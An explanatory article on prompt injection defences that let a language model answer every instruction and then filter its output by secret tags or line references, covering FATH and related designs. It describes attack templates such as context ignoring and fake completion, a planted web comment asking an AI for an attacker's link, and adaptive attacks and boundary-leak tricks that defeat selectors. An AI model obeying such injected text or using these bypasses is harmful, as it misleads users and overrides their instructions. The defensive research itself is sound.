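# Answer everything, then select: prompt injection defences that filter a language model's responses by tag or reference

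## Why let a model answer instructions it should not obey

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model to read other people's text. The attacker places an instruction in that text, and the model carries it out as though the user had asked for it. Most defences try to stop the model from obeying. A small group of designs published since 2024 instead lets the model answer every instruction it finds and label each answer. Ordinary program code then keeps the answer to the user's instruction and discards the rest. This approach can be called response selection. The designs make this apparent concession to the attacker because of how the applications put their input together.

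### One prompt for two kinds of text

An application built on a language model usually combines a user instruction, which states the task the user or developer wants done, with external data the model has to read to do it, such as a web page, an email or a job applicant's CV. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) represents the prompt as s ⊕ x, where s is the instruction, x is the data, and ⊕ joins two strings end to end. The model f returns f(s ⊕ x). An attacker who controls some of the data replaces x with an altered version x̃, and the model returns f(s ⊕ x̃) with every component working as designed.

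A user opens a town library's website and asks an assistant to summarise the page in two sentences. The page announces that from March the library will stay open until eight on weekdays and close on Sundays. Below the notice, a visitor has posted a comment that asks any AI system reading the page to include a link to a site for renewing library cards, which belongs to the attacker. The request for a summary is the user instruction, the request for the link is the injected instruction, and the whole page, including the comment, is external data. The user should get two sentences about opening hours and no link. In a 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft describes the same sequence for a web page summary and adds that the attacker can hide the text from the user, for instance by using white letters on a white background.

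A human reader can see that a stranger wrote the comment, but the model has no comparable sign. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, its embedding. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) observe that a word such as "write" gets the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger typed it, with no tag to mark it as instruction or data. They compare this with computers that keep code and data in the same memory, a design that makes buffer overflows possible, in which the machine executes an attacker's data as code.

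Chat models receive role markers around the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and around the user's message, and many applications put quotation marks or XML tags around the data. But these marks are tokens too, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that attacker-controlled text can imitate them.

Pant and colleagues turn the missing boundary into a formula. Suppose someone had to tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely beforehand. The smallest achievable error rate is

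½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions never overlap. The error reaches zero only without any overlap. For raw embeddings the overlap is plain, since instructions and data share a vocabulary. For the deeper layers, where the model has already mixed each token with its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. So the result is a good reason not to expect a guarantee, and it tells a builder very little about how often a given model will go wrong.

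Knowing where a sentence came from would not always show whether it is an injection. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, stress that the same sentence can be an injection under one task and a legitimate command under another. If the library's user had asked the assistant to follow the steps on the page for cardholders, a line about renewing the card might have been part of the task.

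### What the attacker controls

*Robustness via Referencing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker and pastes an instruction into a field that the developer meant for data, such as the text box of a summarising tool. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction arrives through external data, as it does in the library comment, and the user is the victim. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), adds supply-chain injection, in which the attacker plants the text in a training set or in the database from which an application retrieves documents.

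Both published selection designs assume an attacker who can write anything into the data and can touch nothing else: the user instruction, the system prompt, the model's parameters and the surrounding code are out of reach. What the attacker knows is a separate matter. A static attack is a fixed template that takes no account of the defence, while an adaptive attack exploits knowledge of it. Five static attacks recur in the experiments, and each is a recipe for turning x into x̃:

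- The naive attack appends the injected instruction to the data and adds nothing.
- The escape-characters attack puts line breaks or tabs in front of the injected instruction, so that it looks like the start of a new section.
- Context ignoring puts a sentence in front that tells the model to drop its earlier instructions.
- Fake completion puts a made-up answer to the user's task in front, so that the task appears finished.
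- The combined attack chains a line break, a made-up answer, another line break and an ignoring sentence before the injected instruction.

Liu and colleagues tested these templates on GPT-4 in 2023, using 49 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task. On average, the naive attack scored 0.62 and fake completion 0.70, and the combined attack scored higher than both. Researchers still use the templates. *BASIS* (2026) includes versions of them in its non-adaptive tests, along with an attack that falsely claims administrator authority.

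The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal appears in the final output or action. Chen and colleagues count a success whenever the response contains an answer to the injected instruction, so even a correct summary of the library's hours counts if the link is added. Liu and colleagues define an attack as one that makes the application do the attacker's task *instead of* the user's, and their scores measure how well the model does the attacker's task, so a score of 0.62 is not an ASR of 62%. In response selection, the raw output will often contain the attacker's answer by design, so the ASR has to refer to what remains after the program code has filtered it.

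### Suppression, and "ignore" against "ignore"

The common strategy is to prompt or train the model not to follow the injected instruction. A *reminder* after the user instruction tells the model not to carry out any instructions in the text that follows. An *instructional* defence warns that somebody may try to change the task and restates the task. The *sandwich* repeats the task after the data. Delimiters mark where the data begins and ends, and *spotlighting*, a Microsoft technique, can go further by inserting a special character between all the words of the data and telling the model what the character means. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, still includes a defence prompt that repeats its reminder after every piece of text the agent reads, and *PISmith* (2026) attacks the sandwich and the instructional warning, among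 other defences.

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies the weakness of relying on a warning in the prompt. The developer tells the model to ignore additional instructions, and the attacker tells it to ignore previous ones. Both instructions are in the same prompt, and the model has no rule from outside the prompt for deciding which to follow. The developer can word the warning more strongly, but the attacker can also strengthen the injected instruction.

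In their own experiment, the combined attack got GPT-3.5 to return the attacker's web address in 27% of cases when an instructional warning was in place. When the attack text also included an instruction to disregard the warning, the figure rose to 84%, above the 61% for the combined attack on a model with no defence. The 84% and 61% come from different attack texts, so one can't conclude that the warning did harm, but it clearly gave the attacker an instruction to argue against.

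Chen and colleagues ran a broader comparison against static attacks. They used 900 question-answering cases in which the passage carried an injected instruction for phishing, advertising or propaganda. These are the success rates, in per cent, for the simplest and the most elaborate of the five attacks:

| Defence | Llama3.1-8B, naive | Llama3.1-8B, combined | GPT-4.1, naive | GPT-4.1, combined |
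|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.44 | 84.00 | 28.56 | 98.33 |
| Reminder | 80.67 | 83.44 | 16.89 | 41.44 |
| Instructional | 61.89 | 77.56 | 11.67 | 36.67 |
| Sandwich | 27.67 | 42.22 | 9.89 | 16.22 |
| Spotlighting | 33.11 | 88.33 | 10.11 | 17.33 |
| StruQ (fine-tuning) | 0.11 | 56.00 | not tested | not tested |

On the small Llama model, the reminder made the naive attack *more* successful. The reason is unclear, but a warning about instructions may make the model more likely to pick them out. The same prompts work much better on GPT-4.1, where the sandwich cuts the combined attack's success rate from 98% to 16%. Still, an attacker who succeeds one time in six can post more comments. StruQ stops nearly all naive attacks but lets through more than half of the combined ones. Chen and colleagues trained it on the naive attack alone, to see whether the protection would carry over to other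 attacks. Training on a wider range of attacks might give better results, though new attack templates could still get through.

Microsoft calls its system prompts and spotlighting probabilistic defences, meaning that they lower the chance of an attack but do not rule it out. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

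### Letting the model answer

In some successful attacks, Chen and colleagues noticed that the model correctly names the instruction it is carrying out. In their example, the model writes that it is turning to the second instruction, then produces a phishing link. A program that detected this statement could remove the link. Chen and colleagues give no count of such cases, so the observation only hints that the method could work. Stronger evidence has to come from how models behave when the prompt always asks them to name the instruction they are carrying out.

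Both published designs build on that request, FATH with secret tags and Chen and colleagues' referencing method with line numbers. Their procedures differ in detail but share four steps:

1. **Mark the input.** Program code puts marks on the user instruction and on the external data before they go into the prompt. In the library case, the request for a summary gets one mark and the page, comment and all, gets another or several others.
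2. **Ask for labelled answers.** The prompt directs the model to answer the instructions it finds and to attach to each answer a label, a string that links the answer to its instruction. Both designs add worked examples of the format.
3. **Generate.** The model writes one output with several blocks.
4. **Select.** A piece of code outside the model, the selector, looks for the block that carries the user instruction's label. This is the authorised block, and the application passes it on and discards the rest.

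If all goes well with the library page, the raw output and its treatment look like this:

| Label on the block | Content | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| The user instruction's label | From March the library stays open until eight on weekdays. It closes on Sundays. | Passes it on |
| Any other label | A link to the attacker's site | Discards it |

The model returns a set of pairs (tᵢ, rᵢ), where tᵢ is a label and rᵢ is an answer. The selector keeps each rᵢ whose tᵢ equals the label of the user's instruction.

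Unlike suppression, this scheme does not make the two "ignore" instructions compete. The model is allowed to answer the comment as well as the user, and its readiness to follow instructions, which suppression works against, now helps it produce the labels. If the model follows only the comment and never writes the summary, the selector finds no authorised block. A selector that fails closed then returns nothing or an error, so the user loses the summary but does not see the link. To succeed, the attacker needs misassignment, where the model puts the answer to the injected instruction under the user instruction's label.

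That is harder to cause than plain obedience, but still possible. Pant and colleagues' impossibility argument does not cover external code like the selector, but the selector relies on labels that the same model generates from the same mixed prompt. If the model writes the link inside the summary block, the selector will pass it on.

FATH's name contains the word "authentication", and its tags come from HMAC, a standard cryptographic function for computing message authentication codes. A message authentication code is a short string that a sender computes from a message and a secret key, which HMAC does with a hash function. A receiver who holds the same key can recompute the code, and a match shows that someone with the key produced it for exactly this message and that nobody has altered the message since. A digital signature gives a similar assurance but uses a private key for signing and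 a public key for checking, so people who could not have produced the signature can still verify it. In response selection, a language model copies the tag next to text it wrote itself, so a matching tag proves less than a valid code or signature normally does.

The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues sorts 41 papers on defences by where they intervene: in the model's input and output text, in its parameters and internal states, or in the actions an agent takes. It places FATH, and judging by its description referencing too, at the text level under "prompt enhancement", in a subgroup for separating inputs and outputs. This placement is fair, since neither design changes the model's weights or an agent's permissions. But the survey describes referencing as a way to keep the model on its task despite distractions, which is a description of suppression. In Chen and colleagues' design, the model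 may well get distracted, and the protection comes from code that deletes the resulting output.

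## Building a selector with secret tags

FATH, short for Formatting Authentication with Hash-based Tags, is the earlier of the two published selectors. Wang and colleagues released it in October 2024 for developers who can't retrain their model, or can't afford to. It therefore consists of prompt text and a small amount of program code around the model call. For every request, the code goes through the same steps:

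1. It generates five new tags.
2. It wraps the user instruction in one tag and the external data in another.
3. It looks up worked examples for similar instructions and writes the new tags into them.
4. It sends the model a policy, the examples and the wrapped input.
5. It searches the model's output for the authorised tag and returns the text inside.

Between steps 4 and 5, the model writes a verdict on whether the data contains instructions, then a block of reasoning, then the answer to the user. If it has found an injected instruction, it adds a last block for any other text.

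### Five tags for one request

The code computes the tags with Python's `hmac` package. In outline,

tagᵢ = HMAC(k, mᵢ),

where k is a secret key that only the application holds and mᵢ is a message that changes with every request. Wang and colleagues call these inputs "dynamic state messages", and a builder has to decide what goes into them. A request number combined with the position of the tag, from one to five, would be enough to make every tag different.

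Each tag in the published prompts is eight hexadecimal digits long. HMAC's full output is at least 32 digits with any of the usual hash functions, so the tags are presumably truncated. Eight digits still allow 16⁸ values, about 4.3 billion, so an attacker who has to put a guess into a web page before the request exists will almost never guess correctly.

Each tag has one job. The last column gives invented values for the library example.

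| Tag | Side | What it encloses | Library request |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAG₁ | Input | The user instruction | `a41c9e07` |
| TAG₂ | Input | The external data | `5d20b8f3` |
| TAG₃ | Output | The model's reasoning | `c7f6120b` |
| TAG₄ | Output | The authorised response, which answers the user instruction | `19be64da` |
| TAG₅ | Output | The unauthorised response, meaning anything else | `e83a075c` |

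The input tags protect the boundary around the data. If a developer always used the same pair of markers, an attacker could write the closing marker into a comment, and whatever followed would appear to be outside the data. When the tag changes with each request, the attacker can only write the wrong marker. Output tags give the same protection. A visitor who wanted to plant a ready-made authorised block on the library page would need TAG₄, because the selector ignores blocks with any other tag.

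The model sees all five tags because it has to copy three of them into its output. Secrecy keeps the attacker from writing the authorised tag directly, but the attacker can still ask the model to write something inside it.

### The policy and the demonstrations

The system prompt contains what Wang and colleagues call the security policy. It first describes the layout of the input, with the instruction between one pair of tags and the text between another. It then declares that the text has no authority to give orders and that the model must not respond to any instruction in it. The rest is a procedure with two branches, and the model has to choose between them by looking for additional instructions in the data:

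- If it finds any, it writes a fixed warning line, its reasoning inside TAG₃ and the answer to the user inside TAG₄. It may then add comments inside TAG₅.
- If it finds none, it writes a fixed all-clear line, its reasoning inside TAG₃ and the answer inside TAG₄. This branch has no TAG₅ block.

The order matters because a language model generates each word based on the words before it. By the time the model starts the authorised block, it has already written that the data contains a foreign instruction and that it will answer only the user. In the printed examples, the reasoning ends with a draft of the answer, so the model mostly just has to copy it into the authorised block.

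The demonstrations follow the policy. They are complete worked examples of input and output, arranged in pairs of one clean and one injected. The code picks them from a stored set by comparing their instructions with the user's, using Sentence Transformers. This software library turns sentences into vectors so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. A request for a summary will therefore usually bring up examples of summarising. The search uses only the user's instruction, so text on the web page does not affect which examples the model sees.

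Wang and colleagues print a pair of examples, one clean and one injected, in which the user wants a short summary of a news item about a Korean bank. Both examples contain the same instruction, news item and authorised answer, word for word. The injected example adds only an attack at the end of the news item, which asks for the sentiment of a film review, and the extra output that results. The pair therefore shows the model that an attack should not change the authorised answer.

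The demonstrations carry the current request's tags, so the code has to insert them for each request. The prompt therefore contains several authorised blocks before the model responds. The selector has to search only the model's output, or it may return the summary of the bank story from the demonstrations.

The wrapped input comes last. After the data, a closing line repeats the user instruction in full, names the tags around the instruction and the data, and asks for the answer inside TAG₄. Repeating the instruction after the data is the same technique as the sandwich defence.

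All this wording is specific to the application. Wang and colleagues used quite different prompts for their text tasks and for their tests with tool-using agents. They list the manual work of writing such prompts as a limitation, along with the need for a model that follows instructions well enough to keep to a fairly long procedure.

### The library request, from input to answer

For the library page, the last part of the prompt looks like this, with descriptions in place of the longer texts:

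```
<a41c9e07> Summarise this page in two sentences. </a41c9e07>
<5d20b8f3> (notice about opening hours)
(visitor's comment that asks for a link) </5d20b8f3>
(closing line: repeats the request and asks for
the answer inside 19be64da)
```

If the model follows the policy and the injected demonstration, it produces a raw output of this form:

```
(warning line: unauthorised instructions found)
<c7f6120b> The page contains an additional instruction.
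I will only respond to the request for a summary. </c7f6120b>
<19be64da> From March the library stays open until eight
on weekdays. It closes on Sundays. </19be64da>
<e83a075c> (link to the attacker's site) </e83a075c>
```

The selector then looks for `19be64da` and returns what stands between the opening and the closing tag, so the user reads two sentences about opening hours. In the notation of the FATH paper,

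R = 𝒱(Y, TAG₄),

where Y is the raw output, 𝒱 is the parsing function and R is the response that the user receives. Wang and colleagues call this step authentication verification, but it is a plain string search. The application doesn't compute a code over the answer. If the search finds no matching tag, the application does not proceed. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, who tested FATH against a system of their own, add a detail that matters when a tag occurs more than once: the selector takes the last authorised block.

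𝒱 uses only the raw output and TAG₄, and ignores the warning line, the reasoning and the TAG₅ block. The model's verdict can therefore help only by affecting what the model writes afterwards. If the model reports no injection on a page that has one but still writes a clean summary inside TAG₄, the user is safe. If it correctly reports the injection but includes the link in the summary anyway, the selector passes the link on. A developer could log the warnings or have the application stop when one appears, but stopping would leave the user without an answer after every false alarm.

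### How much does FATH answer?

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues contrast FATH with defences that try to keep a model from answering additional instructions. They write that FATH requires the model to "answer all received instructions" and filters afterwards. The prompt in their appendix doesn't quite do this. Its policy forbids the model to respond to instructions in the data. It lets the model comment on them in the TAG₅ block, but never requires an answer to the injected instruction.

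The injected demonstration contradicts the policy. In its reasoning block, the model writes that it will not respond to the new instruction, but in the TAG₅ block it does, giving "positive" as the sentiment of the film review. The same pattern appears elsewhere. The general template for a variant without tags has a slot for the injected answer in the unauthorised section, and the demonstration for tool-using agents puts the attacker's tool call in that section.

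A model thus receives a prohibition and an example to imitate that violates it. Wang and colleagues print only one complete output from a real test, and it follows neither the prohibition nor the example very closely. The user had asked for the odd one out among Twitter, Instagram and Telegram, and the attacker wanted the model to print a particular word. Llama 3 wrote a warning about the attack, said it would ignore the new instruction and put "Instagram" in the authorised block. Telegram seems the better answer, but a selector doesn't check whether an answer is right. In the TAG₅ block, the model wrote a remark about hashtags and emojis that neither answers the attacker nor comments on the attack.

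"Answer everything" describes FATH only loosely. The prompt discourages the model from following instructions in the data, but if the model follows them anyway, it can put the result where no user will see it.

FATH still has the conflict between two "ignore" instructions that Wang and colleagues set out to end, because an attacker can write text that argues against the policy's prohibition. But FATH depends less on the outcome, since the injected instruction must both override the policy and get its answer into TAG₄.

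Detection also becomes part of the defence, because FATH's model must judge whether the input contains an attack before it knows which format to use. It would not need to do this if it simply answered and labelled every instruction. If it overlooks the injection, it uses the format without a TAG₅ block, which leaves no proper place outside the authorised block for an answer to the attacker. The model might still omit that answer, or write it outside all tags, where the selector would drop it. But the TAG₅ block is missing exactly when the model has failed to recognise the attack, which seems to be when it is most needed.

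The mixture also affects how to interpret the test results. A low attack success rate could mean that the model answered the attacker and the selector removed the answer, or that the model never answered the attacker. The final output is the same in both cases. Telling them apart would require counting how often the raw output contained the injected answer, and in which block. The result tables in the FATH paper include success rates and quality scores but no such count.

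### Static attacks on two models of 2024

For the tests, Wang and colleagues extended the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, whose seven tasks are a narrow sample of what people ask of an assistant. The extended version, OpenPromptInjection+, draws the user's tasks from Stanford Alpaca, a public collection of examples for training models to follow instructions. Many Alpaca examples have an instruction and a separate input, such as a request to find the odd one out and a list of words. The instruction serves as the user instruction and the input as the external data. The attacker's tasks are of three types:

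- In *URL injection*, the model is to return a web address. The addresses come from a program that generates fake ones, and in the printed example the model has to join two halves.
- In *question answering*, the model is to answer an unrelated question that has one clear answer.
- In *classification*, the model is to do one of five tasks kept from the older benchmark: judging sentiment, spam, hateful content, duplicate sentences, or whether one sentence follows from another. Wang and colleagues kept them because Liu and colleagues had found them especially effective as attacks.

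Each type had 100 Alpaca tasks. The models were Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, both with default settings. The baselines were four other prompt defences: the instructional warning, the sandwich, *isolation* (enclosing the data in random strings) and *in-context learning* (showing the model examples in which an injection leaves the answer unaffected).

These are the attack success rates, in per cent, for the combined attack:

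| Defence | Llama 3, URL | Llama 3, question | Llama 3, classif. | GPT-3.5, URL | GPT-3.5, question | GPT-3.5, classif. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 98 | 72 | 61 | 70 | 84 |
| Instructional | 59 | 98 | 66 | 27 | 84 | 74 |
| Isolation | 62 | 93 | 69 | 29 | 63 | 76 |
| In-context learning | 46 | 64 | 47 | 6 | 25 | 40 |
| Sandwich | 38 | 48 | 24 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| FATH | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

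Isolation gave Llama 3 almost no protection, although it puts random strings around the data much as FATH does. The sandwich defence was the best baseline and came close to FATH on GPT-3.5 for web addresses, but it was far behind everywhere else. Across all five static attacks and three task types, FATH let through 47 of 1,500 attempts on Llama 3 and 3 of 1,500 on GPT-3.5. Ordinary answers received somewhat lower quality ratings with FATH.

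A zero in this table means that none of 100 attempts succeeded. By the usual rule of thumb, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be a lot for an application that processes thousands of pages a day. The data in the printed Alpaca examples is also very short, and in two cases it is just a list of three words. An injected instruction may be easier for a model to detect there than in a long web page, which can contain imperative sentences as part of its normal content.

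Llama 3's worst static result under FATH was 10%, and it came from the naive attack, the simplest of the five. The naive attack succeeded 8%, 2% and 10% of the time on the three task types, compared with 0%, 1% and 4% for the combined attack. Without a defence, the combined attack succeeds more often than the naive one on all three. Each figure comes from only 100 attempts, so the reversal could partly be chance, but it would also make sense if the model relies on recognising attacks. The injected demonstration in the printed prompt contains a sentence telling the model to drop its earlier instructions, and so does the combined attack, while the naive attack is a bare request without such a sentence.

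This overlap makes the static tests easier than they look, because the prompt includes a solved example very similar to the attack just before the attack itself. The film-review task in the demonstration is even the same kind of task as one of the five classification tasks in the benchmark. A real attacker would not necessarily write in the style of the examples.

The baselines also don't isolate what the output tags and the selector add. Each of the four corresponds to something that FATH already includes: the prohibition in the policy, the repeated instruction after the data, the random strings around it, and the demonstrations. The table therefore shows only that the whole of FATH beats each of these parts by itself. When Wang and colleagues took out the output tags and the reasoning, the combined attack still succeeded in no more than 6% of cases on GPT-3.5. Against fixed templates, then,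 the parts of FATH meant to suppress injected instructions seem to provide most of the protection, but the selection becomes important once the attacker knows the defence.

Both models date from before the paper, and much stronger ones have long since replaced them. FATH might work better with stronger models because it relies heavily on a model's ability to follow instructions. Weng and colleagues tested it on somewhat newer models in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that call tools. Attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time on DeepSeek-Chat and 13.9% on GPT-4o-mini. None succeeded on GPT-5-Chat, compared with 69.4% without a defence. The tasks differ too much from Alpaca questions to compare these results directly with the 2024 figures. However, they also tried attacks written specifically against FATH on GPT-5-Chat, and one of these got the injected answer into the authorised block in 54% of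 question-answering cases.

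## Choosing the labels, the extraction rule and the response to errors

FATH combines several design choices that a builder could make separately: what a label refers to, how long it stays valid, who writes it, and what the selector does with output that doesn't fit the format. Referencing, the design by Chen and colleagues, differs from FATH on most of them. Its code cuts the external data into lines of at most 32 words and numbers them. The user instruction is always line 1, whatever its length. For each instruction it finds, the model writes the line's label, restates the instruction, answers it and adds an end marker. The selector keeps whatever is labelled as line 1. On the 900 question-answering cases described earlier, no static attack succeeded more than 4% of the time against any of three small open models.

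### What the label refers to

The source is the easiest thing to label, because the application knows where it got each piece of text. A baseline defence in *INFUSE* puts everything an agent reads between markers that give its origin, such as file content, or label it as untrusted data if the origin is unknown. The model can read these markers, but a selector can't use them unless the model repeats them in its output.

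Line labels are more precise, and the model only has to output the label of the line containing an instruction, without assessing whether the instruction is legitimate. A developer could also use a log of raw outputs to find which line of the page held the attack. A cut may fall in the middle of an injected instruction. Chen and colleagues show a case where this happened, and the model carried out the instruction and cited the earlier of the two lines. This did no harm because neither was line 1. Changing the length of the lines moved the average ASR on Llama3-8B by at most 1.11 percentage points. Cutting the text into lines gives no protection by itself, as the combined attack succeeded in 84.00% of cases on Llama3.1-8B without it and in 85.67% with the cutting alone.

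Chen and colleagues added the line labels because models do not always copy an instruction exactly when they restate it, and some summarise it. Their selector uses only the label and does not compare the restated instruction with the original.

FATH's output tags mark roles, so three are enough for a page of any length, but the model has to judge what is authorised. If it mistakes the comment on the library page for part of the user's request, it will probably choose the wrong tag too. A model that only has to give a line number could make the same mistake and still cite the right line. This favours line labels, but neither paper compares the two kinds of label on the same tests.

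### How long a label stays valid

A fixed label is the simplest to build but also the easiest to attack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the label of line 1 can ask the model to start the injected answer with it.

One remedy is to keep the label fixed and remove it from the data. StruQ, the fine-tuning defence from the earlier comparison, works this way. According to the survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), code filters the delimiters out of the user data, and a specially trained model follows only the structured prompt. The survey reports success rates below 2% for hand-written attacks, but 58% for attacks optimised by gradient-based search. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of AI systems that screen job applications, points out that a team using a hosted model can't do this kind of training.

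The other remedy is to change the label. Chen and colleagues tried a version of referencing that draws the authorised label at random from a vocabulary for each interaction. Static attacks then succeeded in at most 0.56% of cases on three models. These attacks hardly test the change, because they don't use the label even when it is fixed.

More evidence comes from polymorphic prompt assembling, a related technique that changes only the markers around the input (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025, *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*). For each request, code picks a pair of separators from a pool, puts the untrusted text between them and tells the model to ignore instructions in that text. The output has no labels to filter by.

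To build the pool, they wrote 100 separators, threw out those that strong attacks broke more than 20% of the time, and had a language model produce variations on the best. This gave them 84 separators with an average breach rate of at most 5%. They then ran 1,200 attack samples five times on each of four models. Llama-3.3-70B did worst, with 8.17% of attacks succeeding, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 4.28%. The rates for GPT-4 (1.92%) and GPT-3.5 (1.83%) were almost the same. On Llama, attacks that assign the model a role succeeded 33.4% of the time.

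For an attacker who knows the whole pool, they estimate the chance of success as

P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) · p̄,

where n is the number of separators and p̄ is the average chance that an attack works despite a wrong guess. The formula assumes that a right guess always works. With n = 84 and p̄ = 5%, P is about 6.1%. An endless supply of separators would bring it down to 5% and no further. Most of the risk therefore comes from attacks that succeed without knowing the separator.

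Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the pool of separators with new ones generated for every request. Each separator has the word BEGIN or END and 24 digits from a hash of the time, a session identifier and a random number, placed between rows of equals signs. On Llama-3.3-70B, an attack with disguised spelling and an urgent tone succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts with the pool and in 38 with the new separators. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 45 and 38, a difference that could be due to chance.

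By the formula, fresh separators should gain about one percentage point, so a drop of 50 needs another explanation. The attack text was fixed and contained no guess at the separator, and no separator leaked in these runs. The new separators also look different from many in the pool. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues found that long separators made of plain characters, with explicit words such as BEGIN, protect best, and that emoji separators never brought the breach rate below 10%. The drop may therefore be due more to the form of the new separators than to their freshness.

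The wording around the separators matters at least as much. With the separator list unchanged, five ways of explaining the boundary to GPT-3.5 gave success rates from 21% to 95%. The best explanation stated where the user's input begins and ends, told the model to ignore instructions inside it, and then gave the task in capitals.

The clear advantage of fresh labels is that a leaked label is useless for the next request. Dorzhiev and Liu found that an attack asking the model to repeat the boundary always succeeded, with either kind of separator. In response selection, the authorised label appears in every correct raw output, so anyone who sees a debugging log learns it and, if the label is fixed, can use it against later requests.

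Dorzhiev and Liu recommend adding a secret key with HMAC, as FATH already does, but they did not test this. A selector could also use a random string instead of a hash. The application can store the string until the answer arrives, and a random string of the same length would be just as hard to guess.

### Which part of FATH carries the protection

Wang and colleagues tested FATH with parts removed, using attacks written for each version. These are the success rates in per cent:

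| Version | What a selector can use | Web address | Question | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | 60 | 98 | 72 |
| "Without security policy" | Nothing | 34 | 38 | 56 |
| "Without authentication tags" | Fixed headings | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| Complete FATH | Fresh tags | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The versions' names are misleading. The version "without security policy" still forbids the model to follow instructions in the data, puts random tags around the input and includes demonstrations. It lacks the output tags, the warning line and the reasoning. The version "without authentication tags" keeps the whole procedure but replaces the tags with headings such as "Authorized Section".

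Over the three task types, attacks succeeded 128 times out of 300 without labelled output, 31 times with fixed headings and never with fresh random tags. Labelled sections and written reasoning together account for most of the improvement, and the random tags account for the rest. The table doesn't show how much the labels and the reasoning each contributed, because the version without labels also removes the reasoning.

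The comparison also appears to mix results from two models. The table is labelled GPT-3.5, but its "no defence" row matches the Llama 3 figures elsewhere in the paper, not the GPT-3.5 figures of 61%, 70% and 84%. The other rows probably do come from GPT-3.5, because complete FATH let through 26%, 34% and 31% of adaptive attacks on Llama 3, and a version without random tags would be unlikely to do better.

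Each version also faced a different attack. The attack on fixed headings forged a finished authorised section inside the data, while the attack on complete FATH asked the model to put both answers in the same tags. The prompt with fixed headings also denies authority to the content of the *instruction* instead of the external text, apparently by mistake, which may have weakened this version. The order of the rows is plausible, but the exact differences between them don't mean much.

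### Who writes the label, and what else the model writes

In FATH and referencing, the application labels the input and the model labels the output. Relying on the model for output labels is the weak point of response selection, and a builder might want the application to assign those too. Microsoft (2026) describes an agent framework in which code does all the labelling. It marks every piece of content as trusted or untrusted, and the marks spread automatically through tool calls. But these marks record where data came from. When a model reads a request and a comment together and writes one text, code can't tell which sentences answer the request and which answer the comment.

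Some interfaces let a developer supply the first words of the model's answer, so the application could at least write the opening tag of the authorised block and have the model continue from there. A constrained output format goes further, because the software that runs the model permits only text that fits a given structure, such as one field for the answer to the user and another for everything else. Neither the FATH paper nor Chen and colleagues test either option.

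Either would reduce formatting errors, but the model could still write the attacker's link into the right field. Both could also hide a useful warning sign, a missing authorised block. A model that has followed only the comment might otherwise leave that block out, but if the format requires it, the model has to put something in it. In FATH, opening the block at once would also cut out the reasoning that comes before it, unless the application waits for the reasoning to end and then inserts the tag.

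An older design, *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024), avoids part of the problem by using two models. The first replaces a sensitive command in the user's request, such as "delete", with a secret nonsense word. It sees only the user's request, so an attacker who controls an email can't influence it. The second model reads the rewritten request along with the email. It turns the secret word into the code for a real deletion and the ordinary word "delete" into a different code, which an outside program treats as an error. Both commands get an answer, and the program picks the valid one, much as in response selection.

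Suo reports that no attacker's command produced the deletion code with either GPT-4 or a smaller fine-tuned model. But the smaller model handled only 73% of the user's signed commands correctly in the multilingual group. The tests cover a single command, and the attackers used ordinary words for deletion and did not know about the defence. The method also needs a short list of sensitive commands, so it could guard "delete this file" but not an instruction such as "leave the link out of the summary", which has no secret word.

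It is less clear whether the model should answer the injected instruction or only report it. A report is shorter and keeps phishing links out of the logs, but it requires the model not to follow the instruction, which suppression has trouble achieving. If the model answers, the attacker's text has a place outside the authorised block, but the answer takes up space, and an attacker could ask for something very long. With an output cap like the 256 tokens Chen and colleagues used, the answer to the user should therefore come first.

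The output format also needs a place for the model's reasoning. FATH has the model reason before it answers, then discards the reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that this lowers the quality ratings of the answers. If an application shows the reasoning to the user, an attacker can use it to bypass the selector. For this reason, *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) recommends that filters inspect all the text a model emits, including reasoning returned through a separate channel.

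### Taking the first block, the last block or exactly one

The authorised tag for the library request was `19be64da`. Once the model has written its output, the selector needs a rule for finding the block, and there are three obvious candidates:

- *First* returns the text from the first opening tag to the next closing tag.
- *Last* returns the text from the last opening tag to the next closing tag.
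- *Exactly one* returns the text only if the output contains one opening tag followed by one closing tag, both outside any other labelled block. Otherwise it reports an error.

They agree on a well-formed output and differ on most others:

| Raw output | First | Last | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: the link in the unauthorised block, no authorised block | Nothing | Nothing | Error |
| Duplicated: a block with the summary, then a block with the link | Summary | Link | Error |
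| Duplicated: a block with the link, then a block with the summary | Link | Summary | Error |
| Nested: a block with the link inside the block with the summary | Summary, a stray tag and the link | Link | Error |
| Nested: an authorised block with the link inside the unauthorised block | Link | Link | Error |
| Unclosed: the summary without a closing tag | Nothing | Nothing | Error |
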